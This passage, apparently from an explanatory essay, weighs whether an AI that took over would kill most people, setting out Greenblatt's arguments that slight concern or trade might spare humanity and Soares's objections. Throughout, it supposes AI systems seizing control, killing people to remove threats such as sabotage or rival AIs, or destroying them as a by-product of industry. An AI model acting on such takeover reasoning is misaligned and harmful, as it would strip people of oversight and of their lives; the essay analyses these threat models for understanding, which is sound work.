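Critics reply that people who lead coups want a population to rule, whereas an AI might not. They also point out that an AI only slightly more capable than humanity would have to worry about sabotage, missiles or a rival AI built to stop it, and killing most people would reduce these dangers. A much more capable AI could safely leave people alone. If this is right, the less capable of the two AIs might be more likely to kill most people.

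Having several hostile AIs would also make mass killing more likely, because people would need every one of them to hold back. Suppose there were ten, and each had an independent 5% chance of being in a position where killing most people would help it. The chance that at least one was in that position would be about 40%.

Another reason for hope is that an AI would give up very little by sparing people. An AI that planned to spread through space might lose less than a year by first moving people to safety or protecting the Earth. If its project lasted for billions of years, that delay would reduce the resources it could eventually reach by less than about a billionth. Greenblatt therefore thinks even very slight concern for people could be enough. He considers such concern likely, either because the AI picked it up in training or because other powerful beings, such as aliens, might reward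 it for keeping people alive. He gives this kind of trade more weight than kindness, although the part about aliens is pure speculation.

The main objection is that a slight preference need not lead to even a slight sacrifice. A builder might prefer to leave a bird's nest alone, and still cut down the tree whenever that makes the house cheaper to build. A billionth of a vast amount of resources is still a great deal, and an AI that cared only a little about people might always find something it wanted more. Greenblatt replies that people often do give up small amounts for things they care about a little, however rich they become. It is unknown whether an AI would do the same.

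Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, thinks that even if an AI cared slightly about something like humans, that concern would probably be distorted, and the people who now exist would be unlikely to satisfy it best. Dog breeders, for example, care about dogs but have not tried to preserve the wolf.

The last survivors might also escape because an AI did not bother to pursue them, but only if its other activities left them somewhere to live. Greenblatt expects that an AI with no motive at all to keep people alive would eventually kill everyone, most likely as a by-product of its industry. People could survive on an Earth that an AI was rebuilding only if it made some effort to keep them alive.

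Keeping people alive might take an AI very little trouble. Greenblatt points out that an AI that cared slightly about people might still boil the oceans, as long as it put them in shelters first. His figures would count everyone in those shelters as a survivor. Soares thinks that even the best outcome of a takeover would leave humans in something like the position of zoo animals.
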